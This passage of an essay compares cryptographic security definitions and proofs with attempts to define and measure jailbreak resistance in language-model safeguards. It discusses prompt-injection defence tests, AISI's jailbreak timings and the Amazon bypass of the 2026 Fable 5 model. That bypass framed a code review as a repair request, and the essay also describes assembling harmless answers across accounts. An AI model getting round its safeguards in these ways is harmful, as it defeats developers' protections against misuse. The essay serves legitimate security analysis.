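The parallel with early ciphers is imperfect, because adversarial training has survived with 47% accuracy under attack, and nobody would use a cipher that kept only 47% of messages secret. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the designers' claims, and most other defences in their re-test kept only 0% to 9% accuracy. Still, an undefended classifier labels about 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, whereas an attacker can make the adversarially trained one mislabel more than half of them.

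Carlini's slides, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, use David Evans's comparison of what counts as broken in different fields. Cryptographers call a cipher broken when an attack's chance of success rises from 2^-128 to 2^-127. For ordinary computer systems, the corresponding figures are 2^-32 and 2^-20. In machine learning they are 2^-1 and 2^0, which means researchers accept a defence that fails half the time and call it broken when it always fails. The defences in the re-tests failed by a much more lenient standard than the one applied to ciphers. The slides also list adversarial training as the first class of effective defences and leave a blank for the second.

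Cryptographers learned enough from broken ciphers to produce AES. By contrast, Carlini complained in a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, that after more than six years AI researchers were still publishing defences "that are broken by undergrads". But Carlini thought they had become very good at testing defences properly when they tried hard, and had made surprising progress on certified robustness, which replaces testing with a proof for a narrowly defined set of attacks.

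The more encouraging results for LLMs come from defences that don't rely on the model to protect itself. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker that learned from its failures tried to extract secrets from nine differently defended systems. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. It helps that a leaked secret is much easier to recognise than a harmful answer. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that a defence outside the model lost no protection under adaptive attack. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before adapting and 2.6% after, but this was a preliminary test with only three runs.

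Nasr and colleagues left out another group of defences, in which an agent settles its plan before reading anything an attacker could have written. Their attack would have been bound to fail against these defences in most of the test scenarios. But such an agent can't do tasks where the right plan depends on what it reads.

### Safeguards that take longer to break

The safeguards on commercial models have improved considerably, despite the poor record of published defences. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports a roughly 40-fold increase between model generations in the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours. In 2026, participants in the Fable 5 bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding one. The bounty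 figure isn't directly comparable, because it combines the time of many people of unknown skill. But the difference is so large that the best safeguards of 2026 very probably resist attack far longer than those of 2023 and 2024 did.

This is better evidence than a benchmark score, because AISI's testers could adapt their methods to each system. Davies said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, that attacks had become more sophisticated as defences improved. If so, the 40-fold figure may understate how much the safeguards improved.

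AISI nevertheless broke every system it tested, which is consistent with what Nasr and colleagues found. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and asked whether each defence could be broken at all, whereas AISI measured how long it took. Athalye and colleagues argued in 2018 that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. That argument is reasonable for a classifier that an attacker can copy and study in private, but less convincing for a model on a company's own servers, where several hours of suspicious requests give the company a chance to notice and close the account.

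The improvement is also uneven. In the tests that Davies described, it took five hours to get help with biological misuse but ten minutes to get other harmful content. Davies attributed the gains to developers' engineering work on safeguards. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

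## Security defined as a game, and proof by reduction

AISI's testers and the participants in the Fable 5 bounty could report only on attacks they had thought of. Cryptographers had the same problem with ciphers and found a partial solution. They define security without mentioning any particular attack, then prove that a system meets the definition if some simpler problem is hard.

### Perfect secrecy

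Shannon published his definition of secrecy in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). The paper grew out of a classified report he wrote in 1945 (Diffie, 2015).

A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the probability an eavesdropper gives to any message. Formally, P(M|C) = P(M) for every message M and every ciphertext C that can occur, where P(M) is the eavesdropper's probability for M before seeing C and P(M|C) is the probability afterward. An eavesdropper who thought there was a 90% chance that the message was "attack" still thinks so after intercepting the ciphertext. The definition sets no limit on the eavesdropper's computing power.

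The one-time pad meets this condition. It is the Vigenère cipher with a keyword that is completely random, as long as the message and never used again. The ciphertext UICW could be "tell" encrypted with the key BERL, "fire" with PALS or "hold" with NURT. For every four-letter message, exactly one of the 456,976 four-letter keys produces UICW. All the keys are equally likely, so every message had the same chance of producing this ciphertext, and seeing it gives the eavesdropper no reason to favour one message over another. Computers do the same with bits, using an operation called XOR that flips each bit of the message where the matching bit of the key is 1.

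A cipher for n-bit messages needs keys of at least n bits to be perfectly secret. Suppose it has fewer keys than possible messages. An eavesdropper with unlimited time can decrypt the ciphertext with every key and list the results. Each key gives one message, so at least one possible message is missing from the list. The eavesdropper can rule that message out, so its probability has changed and the secrecy isn't perfect. The key also can't be reused for a second message, because subtracting one ciphertext from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two messages.

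Anyone who wants to send a gigabyte with perfect secrecy must first deliver a gigabyte of key by another secure route, which is rarely practical. AES protects large amounts of data with a 128-bit key, so it cannot meet Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy.

### Semantic security

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali developed a definition of security that ciphers with short keys can meet. They presented it in *Probabilistic encryption & how to play mental poker* (1982) and published the full version as *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984). Their definition, semantic security, assumes that the attacker has only a feasible amount of computing power. A system meets it if such an attacker can learn nothing about a message from its ciphertext that they couldn't work out without the ciphertext.

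The definition needs the comparison with an attacker who has no ciphertext. If a general orders an attack on nine days out of ten, someone who always guesses "attack" will be right 90% of the time without seeing the ciphertext. The cipher has failed only if the ciphertext lets someone do noticeably better than that. The definition also covers every property of the message, from its full text to a single bit.

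Goldwasser and Micali had good reasons to demand so much. Public-key systems at the time relied on functions that were easy to compute and hard to reverse. But a function can be hard to reverse in general and still easy for messages with a special structure, such as English sentences. It can also hide the message as a whole while revealing part of it.

One of their examples uses the remainder when 2^x is divided by 11. If a suitable very large prime replaces 11, nobody knows a fast way to recover x from the remainder on an ordinary computer, but anyone can find out whether x is even. With 11, they can raise the remainder to the fifth power and divide by 11 again, which leaves 1 if x is even and 10 if it is odd. For example, 2^6 leaves 9, and 9^5 leaves 1, while 2^7 leaves 7, and 7^5 leaves 10. A system that hid messages in the exponent would therefore always reveal the last bit of each message.

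Richard Lipton had found a leak of this kind in a scheme for playing poker over the telephone. An opponent could compute one bit of information about a hidden card without reversing the underlying function, and a bit that reveals a card's colour is enough to make the game unfair.

### The game

It is hard to check semantic security directly, because it covers every property of every message. Goldwasser and Micali proved that it follows from a simpler condition, which cryptographers now describe as a game between an attacker and a referee. For a cipher with a shared secret key, the game goes like this:

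1. The referee picks a key at random and keeps it secret.
2. The attacker submits any messages and receives their encryptions.
3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, M0 and M1.
4. The referee tosses a coin to choose one of the two, encrypts it and returns the ciphertext.
5. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, including those of M0 and M1.
6. The attacker guesses which message the referee chose, and wins if the guess is right.

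In a public-key system, the attacker can encrypt messages without the referee's help.

Anyone can win half the time by guessing. Cryptographers therefore define the attacker's advantage as twice the probability of winning, minus 1. It is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who always wins. An attacker who wins 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5. The cipher is secure in this sense if no attacker with feasible computing power can get more than a negligible advantage.

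Although the game involves only two messages, it covers any property of a message that an attacker might learn from its ciphertext. Suppose a program could read the last bit of a message from its ciphertext. An attacker could submit one message ending in 0 and another ending in 1, run the program on the referee's ciphertext, and win. The same approach works for any other property that a program can estimate better than by guessing, and Goldwasser and Micali showed that an attacker can find a suitable pair of messages by sampling. So if nobody can win the game, nobody can learn any of these properties from the ciphertext.

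An attacker can always win the game against a cipher that encrypts the same message the same way every time, however long the key is. The attacker asks for the encryption of M0 in step 2 and compares it with the ciphertext from step 4. If they match, the referee chose M0, and otherwise M1. The attacker's advantage is therefore 1. The same attack works against RSA in its basic form, and against AES if the sender encrypts each block separately.

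The attack reflects a real leak, though it may look like a trick that exploits the rules. If an investor sends a broker the encrypted word "buy" or "sell" every morning, an eavesdropper who learns what one of those ciphertexts meant can read all the later orders.

The remedy is to make encryption random. In Goldwasser and Micali's system, the owner publishes a number n, the product of two secret primes, and a suitable number y. To encrypt a 0, the sender squares a random number and keeps the remainder after division by n. To encrypt a 1, the sender multiplies the square by y before taking the remainder. With n = 77, y = 6 and the random number 10, a 0 becomes 23 and a 1 becomes 61. Another random number would usually give different ciphertexts. Because the owner knows that 77 is 7 × 11, the owner can easily tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1. For a large n, nobody knows an efficient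 way for an ordinary computer to do this without the factors. The system was wasteful because it turned every bit of the message into a number about as long as n. Later systems use a random starting value or a counter, which adds much less to the message.

### What the game leaves out

The two messages in the game must be equally long. Otherwise, an attacker could submit a single word and a novel, and tell which one was encrypted from the length of the ciphertext. A cipher could prevent this only by padding every message to the length of the longest one allowed, so a one-word reply could take up as much space as a novel. Goldwasser and Micali assumed that all messages had the same length and defined secrecy only for their contents.

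This omission matters in practice because the sizes of encrypted web pages can reveal which page somebody is reading. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) recounts that three cryptographers introduced a separate definition for hiding lengths in 2011. They proved, under certain assumptions, that a version of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, met this definition. Two years later, one of the three and another researcher attacked that version by measuring response times, which the definition did not cover.

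The game also doesn't cover tampering, and even the one-time pad gives no protection against it. Suppose an attacker intercepts UICW and knows that it stands for "tell". The attacker shifts each letter by the difference between "tell" and "fire" and sends on the result, GMIP. The receiver decrypts this with the correct key, BERL, and reads "fire". The attacker has changed the message without learning the key, even though the cipher still has perfect secrecy.

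Cryptographers therefore treat protection against tampering as a separate property, called authenticity, and give it its own game. The attacker collects encryptions of chosen messages and wins by getting the receiver to accept a ciphertext that the sender never produced.

These narrow definitions make it easy to decide who has won. In the secrecy game, the referee only has to compare a guess with a coin toss. A broad goal such as "keeps communications safe" would have led to arguments like the one over Fable 5 in June 2026.

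### Proof by reduction

To show that a system meets a security definition, cryptographers use a reduction, a procedure for turning any successful attack on the system into a solution to a problem they believe is hard.

An early example is Michael Rabin's system, which encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by n, where n is again the product of two secret primes. Rabin proved that anyone who can find square roots in this setting can also factor n. Suppose n is 77 and a program can find these square roots. You choose a random number, say 10, and give the program 23, the remainder when 10 squared is divided by 77. The possible roots are 10, 67, 32 and 45. The program receives only 23, not the number you started from, so half the time it will return 32 or 45. If it returns 45, you subtract 10 to get 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one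 of the secret primes. If the program returns 10 or 67, you try again with another number.

Goldwasser and Micali noticed a gap between this theorem and the security of real messages. Suppose an attacker's program could decrypt only English sentences. Squaring a random number and giving the result to the program would not help factor n, because the other square roots would almost never spell a sentence. Squaring a sentence would not help either, because the program would return the same sentence. The attacker could therefore read people's mail without being able to factor n. The argument from NP-completeness for the Merkle–Hellman knapsack had a similar gap. Goldwasser and Micali made sure their own proof covered every possible set of messages.

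Reductions can also give numerical limits. AES turns any 128-bit block into another 128-bit block. In a method called counter mode, the sender uses AES to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, without ever reusing one, and treats the results as the key for a one-time pad. A short key thus produces a very long pad. To see how secure this is, consider three sources for the pad:

- **Truly random blocks.** This is a real one-time pad, so the attacker's advantage is 0.
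- **A random shuffle of all 2^128 possible blocks.** The only difference is that a shuffle never produces the same block twice, whereas truly random blocks occasionally repeat. Among q blocks there are about q²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^128. The chance of a repeat is therefore at most q²/2^129, and the attacker's probability of winning cannot change by more than that.
- **AES.** If an attacker did better against AES than against the shuffle, anyone could use that attacker to tell the two apart. They would run the whole game with the unknown source and answer "AES" whenever the attacker won. Let ε be the greatest success that anyone with similar resources can have at telling AES from a shuffle, measured as the difference between how often they answer "AES" in the two cases. The probability of winning then rises by at most ε.

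Advantage is twice the gain over a coin toss, so the result is:

advantage ≤ 2ε + q²/2^128

The first term is the weakness of AES itself. The second is the added risk from using it in this way, which grows with the amount of data the sender encrypts with one key. For 2^32 blocks, or about 69 gigabytes, the second term is 2^-64, roughly one in 18 quintillion. For 2^48 blocks, or about 4.5 petabytes, it is about one in 4 billion. At 2^64 blocks it reaches 1, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. For DES, which has 64-bit blocks, the same calculation gives a limit of 2^32 blocks, or only about 34 gigabytes. Engineers can use these figures to decide when to change keys.

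The proof covers every attack that the game allows, including those nobody has thought of yet. Unlike a benchmark, it therefore gives an upper bound on an attacker's success, provided ε is small. Anyone who beats the bound has found a weakness in AES.

But nobody has proved that ε is small, so the case for AES still rests on failed attacks. The reduction lets cryptanalysts concentrate on AES, and their failures then support all the systems that depend on it. The proof also doesn't apply to anything outside the game. An attacker may steal the key, exploit a programming error, measure the device's power consumption or learn something by submitting altered ciphertexts for decryption.

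### OCB2

The proof can also be wrong. In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published OCB2, a fast method for using a block cipher to provide both secrecy and authenticity. It came with a proof and a bound similar to the one above, and in 2009 it became part of an international standard. In 2018 Inoue and Minematsu showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that an attacker who obtained the encryption of one suitable message could forge another that the receiver would always accept. The forgery required only a few XOR operations and worked with any block cipher, however strong.

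Rogaway's proof first showed that a component called XEX* was secure if the block cipher was, and then that OCB2 would be secure if XEX* were perfect. XEX* hides what goes into the block cipher by combining it with a secret value, the mask. One mode of XEX* applies the mask before and after encryption, and the other only before. The proof that XEX* was secure required that nobody use both modes with the same mask.

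OCB2 broke this rule. It used the "before only" mode for the last block of a message and the other mode for the earlier blocks. A forger could take a genuine two-block message, cut it to one block and alter it slightly. The sender had processed the first block as an earlier block, but the receiver now treated it as the last block and processed it in the "before only" mode with the same mask. The two results differed by exactly the mask, which let the forger predict the tag, the check value meant to reveal tampering.

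Inoue and Minematsu were rereading the proof for educational purposes when they noticed a small gap. They first tried to repair it because they believed the design was sound. Within about three weeks of their publication, other researchers had found ways to recover entire messages. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) combined the results and specified which claims had failed. The attacks broke authenticity, and they broke secrecy against attackers who could submit altered ciphertexts, but they did not affect secrecy against attackers who could not. The related designs OCB1 and OCB3 were not affected because they did not mix the two modes in this way.

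In January 2019, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), the committee responsible for the standard, announced a "major weakness" in OCB2, and ISO/IEC (2020) removed it from the next edition. Nobody had to debate whether a forgery that always succeeds counted as a break.

Before 2018, a user could have cited both a proof and 14 years without a published break as evidence that OCB2 was secure. The proof was false, and it may also have made the lack of published breaks weaker evidence. Inoue and Minematsu note that people widely believed in the scheme because of its proofs, so cryptanalysts probably had less reason to attack it.

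### The dispute over provable security

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had been warning about such problems since 2004. In their first paper on the subject, later published in a journal as *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics was "often of limited relevance" to cryptography. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), Goldreich called their claims "utterly wrong" and their position reactionary.

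In their 2019 retrospective, Koblitz and Menezes divide a security proof into a description of the system, definitions, assumptions and the proof itself, and give examples of failures in each. For Bluetooth, the description was wrong. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof for the method two Bluetooth devices use to agree on a secret key. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann found an attack that gave both devices a key of all zeros 25% of the time. The devices exchange points with two coordinates, but the real protocol authenticated only the first. Lindell's proof treated each point as a single object, so it assumed the check covered both coordinates.

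Assumptions fail too, especially new ones that few people have studied. The security of one public-key system depended on a new problem about systems of equations, and its designers claimed at least 80 bits of security for two sets of parameters. Other researchers recovered the private key for one set in 5 minutes and for the other in 30 minutes.

Even a correct reduction can be too inefficient to be useful. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Koblitz, Menezes and their co-authors calculated that, for reasonable parameters, a well-known reduction turns an attack that takes time T into a solution of the underlying lattice problem that takes 2^504 × T. A fast attack could therefore exist even if the lattice problem were infeasible to solve, so the security of these systems at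 practical sizes has to rest on the best known attacks. MQDSS, a signature scheme, had a valid proof, but its designers also chose its parameters by looking at known attacks. They aimed for 128-bit security, and in 2019 two researchers showed how to forge a signature in about 2^95 operations. The proof gave no guarantee for any particular key size, so this result did not contradict it.

Koblitz and Menezes list ten prominent cases of errors in proofs, seven of them from the field's two leading conferences. A mistake in the proof for OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA, went unnoticed for seven years. Koblitz and Menezes blame the pressure to publish and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers are not expected to read.

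Goldreich's main argument is that cryptography needs rigorous proofs more than other fields do. An attacker acts after the designer has finished and usually does something the designer did not expect. So the designer's intuition about likely attacks is a poor guide, and the designer can justify assumptions only about the attacker's computing power.

Every proof needs an assumption, but Goldreich argues that this doesn't justify simply assuming a system is secure, because people can judge simple assumptions much better than complicated ones. The best example is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This seems impossible for hard problems, and the only reason to believe otherwise is a reduction from the much simpler assumption that some processes are easy to carry out and hard to reverse.

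The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes object to the hype around proofs but write that they do not oppose proofs themselves, which can rule out whole classes of attack and expose weak points during design. Both sides dislike the phrase "provable security". Goldreich thinks "provable" adds nothing to a properly established claim. Koblitz and Menezes fear that engineers will take it as a promise of certainty, and would rather call a security proof an "argument".

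The remaining disagreement is about how much confidence a proof should give someone choosing a system. About two decades before the retrospective, Victor Shoup wrote that such proofs "essentially rule out all possible shortcuts", so that an attacker would have to solve the underlying hard problem. Koblitz and Menezes reply that this has turned out to be wrong "again and again". Shoup was right about what follows from a correct and efficient reduction, as long as the attacker stays within the definition, and none of their examples contradicts that. But his claim was much too confident as a prediction about real systems, and Shoup himself later found the mistake in the OAEP proof.

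Koblitz and Menezes went looking for failures and did not count the proofs that held up, so their examples are a poor guide to how often proofs fail. Checking proofs by computer could make some of these failures rarer. A proof checker would probably have caught the error in OCB2, where the second step violated a condition of the first. It would not have helped with Bluetooth, because Lindell's theorem was about a protocol that authenticated both coordinates, but the devices used one that authenticated only the first.

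## Whether breaking an LLM safeguard can be defined

The referee in the secrecy game only has to compare a guess with a coin toss. Villa and colleagues have designed a similar game for AI systems, including chatbots, classifiers and agents. Their referee has the much harder job of deciding whether the system's answer was acceptable.

### A security game for AI

The game reduces an AI system to two procedures. LEARN turns training data into a model over several rounds, such as initial training on a large body of text and later adjustment with examples and ratings. INFER produces a result from the model, a prompt (the user's request) and a context (whatever else the model reads, such as the developer's instructions or an email it has fetched).

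A rule called φ takes a prompt, a context and a result, and returns 1 if the result is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. We can call φ the harm test, although harmlessness is only part of what it checks. Villa and colleagues imagine someone who asks an assistant "what is my next meeting?" and is told that it is the one after the current meeting. The answer is correct but useless, so it fails. They also treat any answer that reveals confidential data as unacceptable, so φ covers privacy too.

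They first define how well the system must work when nobody is attacking it. A system is p-complete if its result is acceptable with probability at least p for any efficient method of choosing the prompt and context without seeing the model. One such method is to ask the same notoriously confusing question every time, so p describes the worst case rather than the average user's experience.

The security game then goes like this:

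1. The referee trains the model. Depending on the claim, the attacker may be able to see the model after each round or replace some of the training data.
2. If the claim allows it, the attacker sends the model any queries and studies the replies.
3. The attacker chooses a final prompt and, if the claim allows it, the context.
4. The referee runs INFER and applies φ to the result. The attacker wins if the result is unacceptable, unless the win was trivial.

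In Villa and colleagues' example of a trivial win, an attacker who controls all the training data teaches the model that elephants can fly, then asks it whether they can. A second rule, ψ, cancels such wins based on the record of the whole game. It never applies if the attacker cannot alter the training data. If the attacker can, somebody has to decide how blatant the tampering must be before the win stops counting, and Villa and colleagues leave that open.

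Even without an attack, a system sometimes gives unacceptable results, with a probability of up to 1 − p. The attacker's advantage is therefore the probability of winning minus (1 − p). A system is secure at level ε if no efficient attacker with the stated access can get an advantage above ε.

This figure can mislead on its own. Suppose one system fails 1% of the time without an attack and 10% under attack, while another fails 30% and 35% of the time. The advantages are 0.09 and 0.05, so the second system looks more secure even though it fails far more often. A claim would have to report both p and ε. The secrecy game doesn't have this problem because its baseline is fixed at one half, the attacker's chance of winning by guessing.

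### The creative and boring components

Villa and colleagues also prove a theorem about building a system from two parts. They split φ into two criteria, φ1 and φ2, such as harmlessness and helpfulness. A "creative" component generates a result meant to satisfy φ2. A "boring" component checks that result, along with the prompt and context, and accepts or rejects it according to φ1. The user gets the result if it is accepted and nothing otherwise. Classifiers that filter a chatbot's output work similarly.

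According to the theorem, if each component is complete and secure for its own criterion, the combination is complete and secure for both. The combination fails only if at least one component fails, so its probability of failure is at most the sum of theirs. If each component is 99% complete, the combination is at least 98% complete. If an attacker's advantage against each component is also at most 0.01, each component fails under attack at most 2% of the time, and the combination at most 4%.

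The proof sketch does not cover the case where the creative component answers a harmless question in a useful but dangerous way and the boring component correctly rejects the answer. Each component has performed its function, but the user gets an empty result. The theorem holds only if φ accepts that result. But if φ accepts an empty result for every prompt, a system that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

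The proof works for any harm test φ, however vague, because it never has to evaluate φ. But nobody could run the game and find out who won, because φ is, as Villa and colleagues state, "not implementable". They also don't claim that there is one correct φ. Users, developers and regulators may each want a different one. Without regulation, they write, the developer has unique authority over what counts as true and ethical. If a developer wants its model to say that elephants can fly, that answer passes the developer's φ.

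The framework is more productive when everybody agrees on the right answers. Villa and colleagues consider a classifier that learns from n pictures of cats and dogs. They assume that nobody who examines the finished classifier can guess whether a particular training picture had the label "cat" or "dog" with more than a 1/2 + ε chance of being right. If the labels are swapped one picture at a time, each swap hardly changes the classifier, yet after n swaps it should call every cat a dog. They prove from this that its accuracy is at most 1/2 + nε, which is 51% for 10,000 pictures and an ε of one in a million. A classifier that keeps every training label this secret therefore cannot learn much from the labels.

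### What a harm test would have to know

Dual use is the most familiar obstacle to writing down φ for a chatbot. After Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, Anthropic published the categories that its classifiers are supposed to apply to cybersecurity requests:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
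| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws | Allow |

Even the prohibited category includes some things defenders regularly do, such as checking whether they can get past their own detection software. Anthropic prohibits them because it thinks they help attackers far more than defenders. That is a reasonable basis for a policy, but it is an estimate about a whole class of requests, so no one could confirm or refute it by examining a single answer.

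Governments have also had trouble drawing this line in law. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added controls on "intrusion software". Katie Moussouris, who later helped the US renegotiate them, recalls in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the broad wording accidentally covered reporting security flaws and responding to attacks. Exemptions for defensive work took years to win.

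A harm test may also need information about who is asking. A company's security tester and a criminal can send the same prompt with the same code and receive the same result. Since φ has the same inputs both times, it must return the same verdict, even though only the tester has permission to break into the system.

One remedy is to include the user's identity and authorisation in the context, but the developer has to verify them some other way, because an attacker who controls the context can forge them. Anthropic did this on a small scale when it gave Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations. Verification is much harder with a public product. In June 2026, Anthropic could not reliably check even its users' nationality in real time. Even when a developer knows who its users are, it doesn't know what they will do with the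 answers.

Villa and colleagues' game does not count attacks that combine harmless answers into something dangerous. The attacker may be able to query the model many times, but the referee applies φ only to the final prompt, context and result, so an attacker who assembles ten innocuous answers into something dangerous does not win. Villa and colleagues notice a similar weakness in Conseca, which checks each action an AI agent proposes against a security policy. A hijacked agent could propose a series of actions that each look harmless but together do damage.

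The referee could instead apply φ to the record of the whole game, as with ψ. That would help when all the pieces pass through one system. But an attacker can spread the work over several accounts or several companies' models, and then no single developer has the full record. All four working exploits in Trajectory Labs' tests of Fable 5.1 relied partly on a weaker model.

Finally, the harm an answer does depends on what other tools already offer. Anthropic wants to let Fable 5 find only the flaws that other widely available models can easily find. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have greatly helped attackers, but it would add nothing today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. As Anthropic notes, the model's behaviour is the same in both cases.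 A φ that captured this difference would have to change whenever a competitor released a better tool.

### The Fable 5 dispute

Most of these problems came up in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so its safeguards were the only barrier between the public and Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. According to Moussouris, who read their report at Anthropic's request, the safeguards blocked a security review of the code but let the model repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so the output could also help an attacker.

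*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass on 11 June. The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. They gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat, according to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

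That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

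Anthropic's defence relied on capability gain, meaning what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* argued that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had all done so in its tests. Every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

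Anthropic divides jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor jailbreak unblocks something probably harmless that the safeguards block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered the Amazon bypass minor but still trained a classifier to block it.

Officials saw the bypass as a way into Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Sacks also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set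 by Mythos. On this view, it hardly matters that Haiku 4.5 could produce the same output, because the bypass revealed a gap in the safeguards around a much more dangerous model, and someone might later use that gap to get more dangerous output.

Cryptographers reason similarly when they call a cipher broken long before anyone can read the messages it encrypts. But they can usually replace the cipher with a stronger one. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, and many AI security experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way. By that standard, all the safeguards on the market were already broken, so officials could not use it to distinguish Fable 5 from its competitors. They could distinguish it only by the power of the underlying model, which has nothing to do with how well the safeguards work.

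Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Moussouris wrote that the behaviour was "not a guardrail bypass", because defenders find, repair and test flaws every day. She argued that removing the behaviour would make the model worse at defence. An open letter quoted in Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026) disputed that Fable 5 offered any unique "uplift" and pointed out that other models had been finding flaws and writing working exploits since the previous year. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

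Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so most of the signatories were judging the decision without the evidence. The public can't check the government's reasoning either. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). No details of that evaluation came out at the hearing.

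Officials may also have had motives largely unrelated to the bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Tom's Hardware cites another report that the White House suspected a group linked to China of gaining access to Mythos. If officials had such motives, a better definition of a jailbreak might not have prevented the order.

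The government lifted the controls on 30 June without publicly settling who had been right. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong people. According to DW, Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Anthropic reported that government testers had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It is odd to describe the old safeguards that way if they had also justified the order.

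The published accounts of what the model did are fairly consistent. Whether it amounted to a break depends on the definition:

| Definition of a break | Does the Amazon finding qualify? |
|---|---|
| The model does something its safeguards were set to block | Yes |
| The model writes code that exploits a flaw | Yes, in one case |
| An attacker gains something other public models don't offer | No, according to Anthropic's tests |
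| One technique unlocks a wide range of hacking tasks | No |

Anthropic's rules conflict on whether the single exploit was a safeguard failure. The categories it published in July put writing exploits under high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 is supposed to block, so under those categories the safeguards failed. Judged by capability gain, the exploit was harmless, because much weaker models could write it too. Anthropic described the code as a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, whereas Moussouris described it as scripts for testing repairs. Both descriptions could fit the same program, since a good way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop.

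### Choosing a definition anyway

Cryptographers also had to choose their definitions. Goldwasser and Micali chose to ignore the length of a message, though mathematics did not require it, and protection against tampering needed a separate game. AI developers could likewise define a break as one narrow event. For example, they could claim that an agent with access to a password will not reveal it to outsiders. An attacker would prove a break by stating the password.

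This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a definition is worthless unless it covers everything people mean by safety. But when cryptographers choose a definition, they settle what counts as a break before the game starts, and the referee then only has to apply it. A rule against "harmful help with hacking" requires a new judgement about every answer, so two people could accept the rule and still disagree about whether the Amazon researchers had broken it. A claim about passwords avoids that problem, but it would not have reassured anybody worried about Fable 5.

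Another solution is to name a judge. A developer could claim that no attacker with a given budget will get an answer that a particular panel of experts, or a particular version of a judge model, rates as harmful under published guidelines. People could test that claim, and compare models, without first agreeing on what harm is. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak each one reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, whereas less than $300 was enough to jailbreak either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who disagrees with FAR.AI about what counts as harmful can still learn something from a difference that large.

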